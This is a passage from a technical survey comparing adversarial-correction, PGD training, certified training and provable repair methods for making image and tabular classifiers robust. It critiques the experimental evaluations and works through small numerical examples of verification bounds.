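Unlike the cutting-set loop, the algorithm never adds a point. The new cuts only refine the constraints for points already on the list. With 50 points, each round adds 451 cuts, so the twentieth quadratic program has 9,020 cuts.

Suppose the network has a single weight w, starting at 0, and let δ = 0. If the margin at a listed point is 1 − (w − 2)², the network classifies that point correctly when w is between 1 and 3. Linearizing the margin at w = 0 gives the first cut, w ≥ 0.75, but the true margin at 0.75 is still −0.56. Linearizing again at 0.75 gives w ≥ 0.975, and the next cut gives w ≥ 0.9997, so the cuts quickly approach the true lower limit of 1.

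The cuts can also exclude the best correction. If the margin is w² − 1 and w starts at 0.5, the best correction is w = 1, but the first cut requires w ≥ 1.25. Later cuts can't undo this, since they only add restrictions. The ten step lengths help here, because α = 0.7 gives w = 1.025, which is correct and close to the best. Zhao and Kronqvist acknowledge that the procedure is not guaranteed to converge for deep networks. They aim for a network that is clearly better than the original, even if it violates some constraints.

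They also report that the Pareto filter seems to matter more than the choice of ω. This is odd, because for any ω strictly between 0 and 1, the candidate with the lowest weighted sum is Pareto-optimal. So the filter can change the result only by changing how the two quantities are scaled.

In another variant, each cut covers a small region around its point by requiring a larger margin at that point. The total violation fell faster, but accuracy under PGD was about the same. The region was probably too small to affect accuracy, since it allowed a total change of 0.05 over all the pixels, while the attack can change an MNIST image by a total of up to 78.4.

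### Accuracy before and after correction

Zhao and Kronqvist used two convolutional networks for MNIST, with ε = 0.1, and ResNet8, a small residual network, for CIFAR-10, with ε = 8/255. For ResNet8, they simplified each quadratic program by fixing 80% of the weights in every layer. The table shows accuracy (%) on test images before and after correction, using the setting with the best PGD accuracy for each network.

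| Network | Weights | Points | ω | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller MNIST network | 40,908 | 50 | 0 | 97.81 → 97.82 | 12.38 → 70.83 | 3.74 → 62.39 |
| Larger MNIST network | 162,710 | 50 | 0.2 | 98.55 → 98.46 | 15.67 → 74.77 | 4.02 → 65.94 |
| ResNet8 | 174,970 | 40 | 0 | 82.79 → 82.18 | 33.39 → 42.35 | 30.50 → 43.86 |

For the larger MNIST network, accuracy under PGD rises by 62 percentage points, with nine more errors on 10,000 clean images. One adversarial point per digit reached about 46%, while lists of 20, 30 and 40 points reached 50%, 59% and 64%. On CIFAR-10, 20 points gave up to 42.19%, and increasing the list from 40 to 50 points gave no further gain.

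Training loss rose in every MNIST run. For the larger network in the table, it rose from 0.0197 to 0.0290, a 47% increase. These networks therefore exceed the correction problem's limit on the loss, so the theorem connecting the problem's optimal solutions to ε-robustness doesn't apply to them. However, the higher loss did little harm to clean accuracy.

For comparison, Zhao and Kronqvist also added 50 adversarial points to the ordinary training data. The larger MNIST network then scored 5.53% under PGD, 1.5 points above the original. ResNet8 scored 33.00%, a gain of 2.5 points, but lost 7.3 points of clean accuracy. Fifty extra images among 50,000 are unlikely to lower accuracy that much, so most of the drop may reflect differences between training runs.

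This is a weak baseline. In an average over 60,050 MNIST images, the 50 adversarial points have less than a thousandth of the total weight, so they have little effect on training. The correction problem makes them constraints that a solution must satisfy. Giving the 50 points half the weight in the loss would be a better control. If ordinary gradient descent on that loss worked as well, the quadratic programs would be unnecessary.

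### Why a few corrections can help many images

Since 50 safe boxes cover almost none of a perturbation ball, the gains must come from corrections that carry over to other points and images. A linear classifier shows one way this can happen. Correcting the worst point for an image x with label +1 adds a multiple c of that point to the weights:

w = ŵ + c x − c ε sign(ŵ).

The last term moves every weight towards zero by cε. Correcting an image with label −1 has the same effect. Since an attacker can lower any image's score by ε‖w‖₁, smaller weights protect every image, including those not on the list. With 784 pixels and ε = 0.1, this term alone reduces the attacker's effect on each image by 7.84c, provided no weight crosses zero, though the term cx can offset part of the reduction.

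Deep networks may respond similarly to small weight changes, although Zhao and Kronqvist did not test this explanation. It also suggests that too large a correction is dangerous, because some weights cross zero and the attacker can then push those pixels in the opposite direction.

### The search behind the list

Zhao and Kronqvist motivate the correction problem with a defender who has only a few adversarial points, perhaps because they are hard to find. Their experiments don't quite match this situation. They ran PGD on the whole training set, ranked the results by how badly the network misclassified them, and kept the worst few for each class. On MNIST, this meant running 50 attack steps on each of 60,000 images to obtain at most 50 points. The defender still has to attack the whole training set, though before training instead of during it. A defender with 50 arbitrary failures, rather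 than the worst ones, might also see smaller gains.

The reported running times don't include this search. On a laptop processor, correcting ResNet8 took between 67,518 and 107,319 seconds, or about 19 to 30 hours. Evaluating candidates took most of this time. Each computation of the loss on the full training set took about 276 seconds, so 200 candidates need about 15 hours. The quadratic programs took up to 33,763 seconds in total. With 50 points, the first program took 16 seconds and the twentieth took more than an hour, because the cuts accumulate.

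Zhao and Kronqvist present the experiments as a proof of concept. They point out that trying the ten step lengths in parallel would save a lot of time, and a graphics card would also be faster. The hours above therefore can't be compared with the training times for bilevel methods in the previous section.

Counting passes through the network gives a rough comparison that depends less on hardware. A forward run takes about a third of the computation of a full gradient pass, so 200 loss evaluations equal about 67 gradient passes over the training set. The loss gradients needed for the cuts add about 20, and the initial attack on MNIST adds 50. The total, excluding the quadratic programs, is about 137 passes, which equals about 12 epochs of ten-step PGD training. On CIFAR-10, where the initial attack had only three steps, the total is about 90 passes, or eight epochs. The fixed list may therefore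 save no computation compared with fine-tuning on regenerated attacks.

### How strong were the test attacks?

The CIFAR-10 test attack was PGD with three steps of 3/255. The original ResNet8 kept 30.50% accuracy under this attack, whereas ordinary CIFAR-10 networks usually keep almost none under a full PGD attack at ε = 8/255. This suggests that the three-step attack missed many errors.

The corrected networks provide further evidence, because FGSM caused more errors on them than PGD for every list of 20 or more points and every ω tested. In the best case, accuracy was 42.35% under FGSM and 43.86% under PGD. An iterative attack should normally beat a single step, so this reversal is a standard warning sign of poor evaluation. If the three-step PGD attack starts from the clean image and a pixel's gradient changes sign once during the attack, the pixel ends only 3/255 from its original value,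 whereas FGSM always moves it by the full 8/255.

Another possible cause is the scaling of the images. Zhao and Kronqvist normalize CIFAR-10 images by dividing each color channel by about 0.2, but don't state whether the limit of 8/255 applies before or after this step. If it applies afterwards, the limit on the original pixel values is only about 1.6/255.

The MNIST attack is more convincing. It took 50 steps and always found more errors than FGSM, but it used the same settings as the attack that produced the list. Zhao and Kronqvist did not run AutoAttack, compute any certificates, or report how much the results vary between training runs.

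It is hard to judge whether 65.94% is good without a PGD-trained baseline. Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained MNIST network kept more than 89% accuracy under attack at ε = 0.3, three times the limit used here. The comparison is unfair because their network was larger and was trained against PGD from the start, but it suggests that training on the fixed set is unlikely to beat PGD training.

### A fixed list that made an income classifier worse

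*Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (Rivas and Frank, 2026) compares fixed and regenerated attacks on two models trained to predict from census records whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. One is a logistic regression, and the other is a network with one hidden layer of 64 ReLU units. The attacker can change six numerical attributes, such as age and weekly working hours, each measured in standard deviations.

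For the fixed version, Rivas and Frank attacked an undefended model to make ten altered copies of the training data, about 270,000 adversarial records in total. They then trained a new model on the copies and the original data. For the other version, they regenerated the PGD points as the weights changed. They ran a new ten-step PGD attack on every final model. The table shows balanced accuracy in percent. This is the average of the accuracies on the two classes, so guessing would score 50%.

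| Training | Logistic, clean | Logistic, ε = 0.3 | Network, clean | Network, ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 76.45 | 64.12 | 78.27 | 62.75 |
| Fixed PGD copies | 69.56 | 29.58 | 78.61 | 4.45 |
| Regenerated PGD | 74.02 | 71.88 | 77.53 | 74.20 |

Training on the fixed copies was far worse than no adversarial training. The attack fooled the resulting network on 93.61% of the records it had classified correctly, compared with 3.30% for the network trained on regenerated attacks.

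Rivas and Frank conclude that training needs attacks on the current model, but they don't investigate why the fixed copies do so much damage. A likely reason is that the alterations reveal the label. Suppose an attribute averages 0.1 for people with label +1 and −0.1 for people with label −1. The undefended classifier gives it a positive weight, so the attacker shifts it by 0.3 in the harmful direction, to −0.2 and 0.2. With ten altered copies for every original, the averages over the training set are about −0.17 and 0.17. A linear classifier trained on this data learns a negative weight, so the attacker now shifts the original averages the other way, to 0.4 and −0.4. If the new weight is as large as the old one, the attribute counts against the correct label twice as strongly as before.

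The clean accuracies fit this explanation. Logistic regression has only one weight per attribute, so learning from the altered records should reduce its accuracy on the originals, which fell by 6.9 points. The network can treat altered and original records differently, and its clean accuracy did not fall.

This is an extreme case of the danger of weights crossing zero. Zhao and Kronqvist's method may have avoided it because it makes the smallest weight change that corrects 50 points and monitors the clean loss. In this experiment, by contrast, the altered records outnumbered the originals ten to one. The result is therefore strong evidence against training on large numbers of stale attacks, but weaker evidence against the correction problem.

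Rivas and Frank ran three random seeds but kept only the averages for the fixed version, so its variation is unknown. The evaluation also used only one kind of attack, with a single random start. This matters less for the fixed version, because a stronger attack could only lower its score further.

### Correcting only the misclassified points

In *Streaming Adversarial Robustness in Fuzzy ARTMAP*, Cairns, Brito da Silva and colleagues (2026) ran a more detailed comparison on a very different classifier. Fuzzy ARTMAP stores labelled boxes in the input space and gives an input the label of the box that matches it best. It learns from one example at a time by enlarging a box or adding a new one, and doesn't return to earlier examples.

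In the fixed version, Cairns and colleagues first trained the classifier on all the clean images, then generated an adversarial point for each image against that classifier and trained on those points. In the other version, they generated each point against the current classifier, just before training on that point. They also tested both versions with a filter that skips any point the current classifier already classifies correctly.

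The table gives accuracy under attack, averaged over values of ε from 0.05 to 0.35 and over three seeds. The attacks targeted the final classifier and used only clean images that it had classified correctly. Like MNIST, USPS contains digits. Fashion-MNIST contains clothes, and EMNIST-Letters contains handwritten letters.

| Training | USPS | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | EMNIST-Letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
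| No defense | 21.7 | 61.5 | 24.4 | 37.1 |
| All fixed points | 12.6 | 14.8 | 14.9 | 13.0 |
| All regenerated points | 25.9 | 51.2 | 34.0 | 26.9 |
| Misclassified fixed points | 25.4 | 53.6 | 35.1 | 27.2 |
| Misclassified regenerated points | 24.7 | 53.0 | 34.8 | 25.8 |

Without the filter, fixed adversarial points again left the classifier less robust than it was with no defense, and regenerating them helped considerably. With the filter, regenerating them did not help, and the fixed version was slightly ahead on all four data sets, by at most 1.4 points.

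The filtered version is closer to the adversary-correction problem, where a listed point has no effect once the network classifies it correctly with the required margin. So the poor results for fixed lists may come partly from training on points that no longer need correcting. But all four versions of adversarial training, filtered or not, did worse than the undefended classifier on MNIST and EMNIST-Letters.

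The best results came from a filtered, regenerated version that trained first on small perturbations and then on larger ones. It beat the undefended classifier on every data set, with 64.5% on MNIST and 41.3% on Fashion-MNIST. Cairns and colleagues did not try the same schedule with fixed points, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from the schedule and how much from regeneration.

Fuzzy ARTMAP processes points one at a time and only once, so a later update can undo an earlier correction, whereas Zhao and Kronqvist's quadratic program for the correction problem includes all the listed points at once.

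Cairns and colleagues also show that the ranking of defenses depends on the test. When they generated attacks against a separate neural network and applied them to Fuzzy ARTMAP, training on all the fixed points looked like the best defense on USPS, with 63.8% compared with 48.4% for no defense. The ranking reversed when they attacked the final classifier itself.

Zhao and Kronqvist don't say explicitly whether they regenerated the test attacks for each corrected network. If they reused attacks made for the original network, the gains could be largely illusory. Their baseline's low scores suggest that they regenerated the attacks. The baseline MNIST networks, trained with 50 extra points, scored 3.36% and 5.53% under PGD, about as badly as the originals. Attacks made for one network usually do less damage to another, so reused attacks would probably have left the retrained networks with higher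 scores.

### Constraints on a mixture of small networks

Magnouche, Driouch and colleagues (2026), in *CG4AI*, also impose correct answers at listed points, but avoid linearizing a network. They train several small networks and average their outputs with weights λ₁, λ₂, …, which are non-negative and sum to 1. For a listed point x̃ with correct class y, one version of the constraint is

Σ λ_i m_i(x̃, y) ≥ δ,

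where m_i is the margin of network i. Since the networks are fixed at this stage, the constraint is exactly linear in λ, and a linear program finds the best mixture. If the constraint holds, the mixture classifies x̃ correctly. No wrong class can have a higher average score than the average of each network's highest wrong score, so the mixture's margin is at least δ.

When the current networks can't satisfy every constraint, the method uses the linear program to identify the hardest points, then trains another network that concentrates on them. The method can also add new violated points to the list, as the cutting-set loop does.

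Magnouche and colleagues tested this on MNIST with networks of only four hidden units. They generated adversarial images by changing up to 100 pixels and required the mixture to classify them correctly. With 100 training images, the mixture's clean accuracy was 60.0%, compared with 52.4% for a single network. With 1,000 images, the mixture reached 76.7% and the single network 77.3%, so the claim that this version outperforms the baseline holds only for the smaller training set.

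The experiments include no accuracy results for the mixture under new attacks. They show that the constraints needn't ruin clean accuracy, but they provide no evidence about robustness beyond the listed points. The mixture also has an advantage unrelated to adversarial points, because it combines up to 400 networks and is compared with a single network.

### A fair comparison

Zhao and Kronqvist's approach differs from PGD training both in using fixed points and in treating them as constraints. A useful experiment would vary these separately, starting from the same trained network:

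- Gradient descent on the clean images and a fixed list, with enough weight on the list for it to matter.
- The correction problem with the same fixed list.
- Gradient descent on PGD points regenerated after every update.
- The correction problem with new adversarial points added after each round.

Comparing the first two would show whether constraints work better than a weighted loss, and comparing the first and third would show how much regenerating the points helps. The fourth would test whether new points also help when constraints are used.

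All four methods need the same ε and the same total computation, including the search for the initial list and the solution of the quadratic programs. The experiment should compare networks with equal clean accuracy, since each method can trade clean accuracy for robustness. It should evaluate every final network with AutoAttack, generating the attacks against that network, and run each method several times.

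The third method also needs careful tuning. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (2026) finds that fine-tuning an ordinary pretrained model for robustness can work poorly even when perturbations are small, and proposes changing ε on a schedule during training. Badly tuned PGD fine-tuning could therefore make a fixed list look better than it is.

A defender who has only 50 known failures needs a different test. The experimenters should draw the points for this test at random, or take them from another kind of attack, rather than choose the worst ones from an attack on the entire training set. Neither method should run further attacks during training. The test would then compare the correction problem with ordinary fine-tuning on the same 50 points.

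## What can be formally certified under each formulation

Neither formulation certifies a network by itself. PGD training lowers the loss only at the points PGD finds, and a solution to the adversary-correction problem guarantees correct classification only at the listed points and in the tiny safe boxes around them. Proving robustness over a whole perturbation ball requires a positive lower bound on the margin throughout the ball. A verifier can compute this bound after training, or the training loss can include it.

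### Three bounds for one small network

Suppose a network has two inputs and two hidden ReLU units,

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂),

and its margin is h₁ − h₂ − 0.1. At the clean input (0.6, 0.4) the margin is 0.7. With ε = 0.2, x₁ can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8 and x₂ anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6.

Interval bound propagation (IBP) carries these ranges through the network one layer at a time. If the inputs to a linear layer have center μ and radius r, its outputs have

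center Wμ + b and radius |W|r,

where W contains the layer's weights, |W| their absolute values and b its constants. Here x₁ + x₂ has center 1.0 and x₁ − x₂ has center 0.2, both with radius 0.4. Applying the ReLU to both ends of each range puts h₁ between 0.6 and 1.4 and h₂ between 0 and 0.6. The lowest margin that these ranges allow is

0.6 − 0.6 − 0.1 = −0.1,

so IBP can't certify the ball.

The bound becomes loose in the last step. Each hidden unit can reach both ends of its range, but h₁ equals 0.6 only when x₁ is 0.4, and h₂ equals 0.6 only when x₁ is 0.8. IBP stores a separate range for each unit, so it ignores that both depend on x₁. Bertsimas, Boix and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Upper Bounds for Adversarial Training*, point out that in deeper networks IBP assumes the worst cases for all earlier layers can happen together, which often makes the final bound loose.

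Wong and Kolter's convex bound (2018) keeps more of this dependence by enclosing each uncertain ReLU between straight lines. The input to h₂ ranges from −0.2 to 0.6, and the line joining the two ends of the ReLU's graph gives h₂ ≤ 0.75(x₁ − x₂) + 0.15. The margin is therefore at least

0.25x₁ + 1.75x₂ − 0.25,

which is lowest at (0.4, 0.2), where it equals 0.2. This is positive, so the ball is safe.

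A complete verifier finds the exact answer by splitting the problem into cases, a procedure called branch and bound. If h₂ is inactive, the margin is x₁ + x₂ − 0.1, which is at least 0.5 in the ball. If h₂ is active, the margin is 2x₂ − 0.1, which is at least 0.3. The smallest margin is therefore 0.3. With enough time, branch and bound always ends with a proof or an adversarial point. But the verifier may have to check up to 2^k cases for a network with k uncertain units, which is consistent with the hardness results described earlier.

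### Complete verification in practice

A verifier can check a network regardless of how it was trained. Melis and colleagues first discard the images that the network misclassifies and attack the rest with AutoAttack. They then apply increasingly computationally intensive bounds to the images that withstand the attack, and use branch and bound only where those bounds fail. The process can take up to 1,000 seconds per image.

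The MNIST results show how much certification depends on the training method. At ε = 0.1, a network trained on PGD points kept 98.97% accuracy under AutoAttack, so most of the ε-balls around the test images probably contain no adversarial example. Yet the verifier certified none of the first ten images within the time limit. It certified 98.53% of all test images for a network with the same seven-layer architecture that was trained for certification.

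The benchmarks in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) show the network sizes that researchers now try to verify. They include image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters for CIFAR-100 and 3.6 million for TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. One benchmark uses VGGNet-16, which has 138 million parameters, but some of its tasks perturb only a single pixel. Two vision transformers, a newer kind of image network, have fewer than 80,000 parameters each because their designers shrank them to make verification feasible. The tools attempted networks of these sizes but did not reliably find proofs for them. The time limits for all the tasks in each benchmark could total at most six hours.

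Parameter count is also a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The networks in another benchmark have up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, whereas a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072. Zhao and Kronqvist's corrected networks have at most 174,970 weights, so their size would not have prevented a verification attempt. It is less clear whether a verifier would have finished, because PGD-trained networks are hard to certify.

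Even networks trained for certification take a long time to verify. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) reports that verifying its selected CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 2/255 took 1,311 hours for one training method and 1,585 hours for another. Cutting the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image reduced these totals to 208 and 227 hours, lost relatively few proofs, and did not change which networks offered the best trade-offs.

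### Training on an upper bound

Certified training puts the bound inside the loss. Let b_j(w) be a lower bound on the correct class's lead over class j throughout the ball. The training loss for one example is

log(1 + Σ over j ≠ y of exp(−b_j(w))).

The true leads are never smaller than the bounds, so this loss is at least the worst-case loss. With IBP, b_j is an explicit function of the weights and can be differentiated directly. Training therefore no longer needs the attacker's search, which is the lower level of the bilevel problem.

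The log 2 threshold from the first section also applies to the loss computed from the bounds, so a loss below it proves that the network classifies the whole ball correctly. In the small network above, the IBP loss is 0.74, just above log 2 (about 0.69), so it does not certify the ball, even though the true worst-case loss of 0.55 is below the threshold.

Training can also change the network to make the bound tighter. If the weight on h₂ in the margin goes from −1 to −0.5, the IBP bound rises from −0.1 to 0.2 and the true smallest margin from 0.3 to 0.4. The gap between them halves, and IBP now certifies the ball. But the network also relies less on the difference between x₁ and x₂, which may help classify other images. This is one way certified training can lower clean accuracy.

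Bertsimas and colleagues derive a different provable upper bound, for perturbations whose total change over all the pixels is at most ρ (an ℓ1 ball). They split the network into convex and concave parts and compute the bound from a finite set with twice as many elements as the network has inputs. An MNIST image needs 1,568 elements, compared with the roughly 10^236 corners of its ℓ∞ ball. This finite set gives a guarantee for infinitely many perturbations, but the guarantee doesn't transfer well to the balls used elsewhere in this comparison, because covering every ℓ∞ perturbation with ε = 0.1 on MNIST would require ρ = 78.4.

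### From the convex bound to current certified accuracy

Training with IBP has produced higher certified accuracy than training on linear relaxations such as Wong and Kolter's, even though IBP's bounds are looser. Melis and colleagues cite an explanation by Jovanović and colleagues, who found that tighter relaxations make the training objective less continuous and harder to optimize.

Later methods kept IBP but reduced its influence. CROWN-IBP (2020) uses linear bounds for the final output and intervals for the layers before it. SABR (2023) applies IBP to a smaller box around a point that PGD has found, instead of the whole ball. MTL-IBP (2024) mixes the loss at PGD's point with the IBP loss:

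(1 − α) × PGD loss + α × IBP loss.

Two methods from 2026 add a teacher, a network already trained on PGD points. CC-DIST trains the new network to reproduce the teacher's internal features. Melis and colleagues' AD-CERT trains the new network to give an attacked image the same class probabilities that the teacher gives the clean image, and adds the IBP loss.

The mixture weakens the link between a low loss and a proof. A total loss below α log 2 still certifies the ball, because neither term is negative. AD-CERT uses α = 0.5 at ε = 8/255, which gives a threshold of 0.35, and α = 0.01 at ε = 2/255, which gives a threshold of 0.007. A network can have a low training loss that is still above the threshold, so these methods need a complete verifier afterwards.

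Melis and colleagues compiled the following CIFAR-10 results, in percent. SortNet is an architecture in which no score can change by more than the largest pixel change, so a margin above 2ε on the clean input certifies the prediction. The other methods train ordinary ReLU networks.

| Method | Clean, ε = 2/255 | Certified, ε = 2/255 | Clean, ε = 8/255 | Certified, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
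| IBP | 67.49 | 55.99 | 48.51 | 35.28 |
| SABR | 77.86 | 63.61 | 52.71 | 35.34 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 | 64.41 | 54.28 | 35.41 |
| CC-DIST | 81.55 | 64.60 | 55.13 | 35.52 |
| AD-CERT | 79.21 | 65.08 | 53.69 | 35.84 |
| SortNet | 67.72 | 56.94 | 54.84 | 40.39 |

Progress is substantial at 2/255, where AD-CERT's certified accuracy is nine points higher than IBP's and its clean accuracy is almost 12 points higher. In a second comparison, Melis and colleagues report 65.20% certified accuracy for AD-CERT. At 8/255, the best ReLU network's certified accuracy is only 0.6 points higher than IBP's, and SortNet, from 2022, has the highest certified accuracy.

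Even the small gains at 8/255 may be partly due to tuning. Kaulen and colleagues ran 300 training trials for each method and setting, and found an IBP network with 52.59% clean and 35.09% certified accuracy, both within about one point of AD-CERT. They treat differences of up to half a point as insignificant, because repeated runs of one method varied by that much. AD-CERT's lead over CC-DIST at 8/255 is 0.3 points, which is below that threshold.

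At 2/255, better tuning raised CROWN-IBP's certified accuracy from 57.11% to 60.94% and its accuracy on clean images by almost nine points. It still trailed the newer methods, so tuning doesn't explain all of their advantage at this radius.

### The price in clean accuracy and computation

AD-CERT's network has lower clean accuracy than its PGD-trained teacher, by 9.5 points at 2/255 and 19.9 points at 8/255. Its accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 is also lower, at 36.69% compared with 41.99%. In return, the defender gets a proof of robustness for 35.84% of test images, compared with approximately none for the teacher.

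IBP requires little computation per training step. Melis and colleagues count two gradient passes per batch for IBP, the same as for Fast-AT, and 11 for ten-step PGD. But certified training usually runs for longer. At 8/255 their schedule has 240 epochs, so IBP would make 480 passes over the training data. Ten-step PGD would make 330 over 30 epochs, the length of the short schedule they used for some teachers.

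AD-CERT adds attack steps and a run of the teacher. On part of an A100 graphics card, training took 7.4 hours and verification took 72.5 hours at 2/255, compared with 4.4 and 9.9 hours at 8/255. Verification is probably faster at 8/255 because the IBP loss has fifty times the weight there, which makes the network easier to certify with simple bounds.

These times exclude the search for good settings, which can take the most time. Kaulen and colleagues first ranked their 300 trials using bounds that are quick to compute, so they didn't have to run the complete verifier on all of them.

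### Repairing every point in a region

Certified training starts from scratch or nearly so, whereas provable repair, like the adversarial-correction problem, starts from a trained network and searches for a small weight change. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) shows how this can give exact guarantees, first for listed points and then for whole regions.

A ReLU network is linear within each region of inputs where the same units are active. Changing the weights normally alters both the linear function in a region and the region's boundaries. Sotoudeh and Thakur separate these effects by giving the network two copies of its weights. One copy determines which units are active, and the other computes the output. The combined network initially produces the same outputs as the original.

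If the repair changes only one layer in the second copy, the output at any given input is a linear function of the change. Correcting a list of points is then a linear program, and standard software can find the smallest change to that layer, measured by the sum of absolute changes or by the largest one. The linear constraints are exact, unlike Zhao and Kronqvist's cuts, which are linear approximations. If the program has no solution, no change to that layer alone can correct every point on the list.

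Editing the second copy also leaves the region boundaries unchanged. The output remains linear in the input within each region, so if a linear requirement such as "the correct class leads by at least δ" holds at every vertex of a region, it holds throughout that region. The same argument applies to an ordinary ReLU network if the repair changes only the output layer, because those weights do not affect which units are active. Changing several layers of the second copy would still preserve the regions, but the output would contain products of the unknown changes, so the problem would no longer be a linear program.

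In one of Sotoudeh and Thakur's examples, a network with a single input x has an output that falls linearly from −0.5 at x = 0.5 to −1 at x = 1, then stays at −1 up to x = 1.5. The repair must keep the output between −0.8 and −0.4 on the whole interval. The vertices are 0.5, 1 and 1.5, with 1 counted once for each region that meets there. Reducing one weight from 1 to 0.8 changes the outputs at the vertices to −0.4, −0.8 and −0.7. Since the output is linear between neighbouring vertices, every point in the interval now meets the requirement.

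The double counting at x = 1 matters because a network with two copies of its weights can jump at a boundary. Another of their examples corrects the same network only at x = 0.5 and x = 1.5, where the repaired network outputs −0.8 and −0.2. Its output falls to −1.6 as x approaches 1 from below and is about −0.47 just above 1. The repair is correct at both listed points, but it makes the network behave worse between them.

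The number of vertices limits how large a region this method can handle. Sotoudeh and Thakur cite theoretical results that a network with m units is expected to have on the order of m^n linear regions in an n-dimensional set. With 100 units, that is about 100 regions along a line, 10,000 in a plane, and 10^1568 in the 784 dimensions of an MNIST ball. In practice, they compute the regions for lines through large networks and planes through medium-sized ones. A line can still be useful. For example, a line from a clean image of a digit to a foggy version contains every intermediate amount of fog.

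The number of linear regions a ball crosses is a bigger obstacle to certification than the number of corners it has. If the whole ball lies within one linear region, the explicit formula for a linear classifier's worst perturbation can replace the ball's 2^784 corners with a manageable number of inequalities. But a ball usually crosses many regions, and each needs its own constraints.

Neither of the two related 2026 methods described earlier removes this limit for image classifiers. Magnouche and colleagues' mixture of networks covers only listed points, and *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* repairs controllers, not image networks.

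### Which inputs each guarantee covers

A guarantee can cover the listed points, whole balls around training examples, or inputs not used in training. The table shows what each method can prove.

| Method | Listed points | Balls around training examples | New inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | Only by running the network on each point | No | No |
| Adversary-correction problem | Yes, if the solution satisfies every constraint | No | No |
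| Point repair | Yes | No | No |
| Region repair | Yes | Only parts with few dimensions | No |
| IBP training | Points inside certified balls | Where the IBP loss is below log 2 | After computing the bound for each input |
| Complete verification after any training | Points inside certified balls | Where the verifier finds a proof | After verifying each input |

Zhao and Kronqvist's algorithm may return a network that violates some constraints, so even the guarantee for the listed points requires a check. Checking 50 points takes 50 runs of the network. Proving ε-robustness takes much more computation, because the verifier has to succeed on the ball around every correctly classified training example. None of these proofs extends to a new image, since its ball may lie outside all the others.

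Certified accuracy on a test set rests on a separate proof for each certified image, but it is only a statistical estimate of certified accuracy on future images. If a network certifies 35.84% of 10,000 randomly drawn images, the 95% margin of error is about 0.9 percentage points. This assumes that nobody used those images to choose the network, but Kaulen and colleagues report that researchers commonly tune certified training on the test set. When they tuned on separate validation images instead, every method's trade-off at 2/255 got worse. Tuning on the test set leaves the individual proofs valid, but the share of certified images is probably lower on new data.

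A defender can also compute a certificate when a new image arrives. The correct label is unknown then, so the certificate shows only that the network gives the same label throughout the image's ball. If an attacker has altered an image by at most ε, the original lies in the ball around the altered version. A certificate for the altered version therefore proves that the network would have given the original the same label, right or wrong. IBP can do this check in about the time of two ordinary runs of the network, while a complete verifier may take minutes and still not reach an answer.
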